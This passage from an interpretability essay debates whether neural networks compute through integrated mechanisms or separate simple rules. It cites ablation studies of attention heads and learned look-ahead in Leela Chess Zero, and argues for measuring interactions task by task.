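A defender of integrated computation can answer that near-zero entries are weak evidence of independence, since backups and averaging over prompts can both hide a real dependence. Parts that work in parallel can also belong to one method, as the circles in modular addition do. This reply is strongest where researchers have traced an intermediate result directly, as with the gap between months. It is weakest where the only evidence is that the interacting parts are important. For example, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues take the large damage from ablating their most synergistic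 heads as support for higher-order computation, but removing a simple rule that many prompts need would also do large damage.

The two sides may also be describing different parts of one model. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, whose network judges a position in a single pass. They found that the network represents its own best future moves and that these representations are crucial to its choice in certain positions. In other positions, pattern recognition may be enough. A language model could likewise recall the answer to 2 + 2, estimate a second sum from rough ranges and carry digits in a third. An interaction matrix averaged over all three kinds of prompt would describe none of them, so it makes more sense to measure each task separately and, within a task, to use only prompts that need the step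 being studied.
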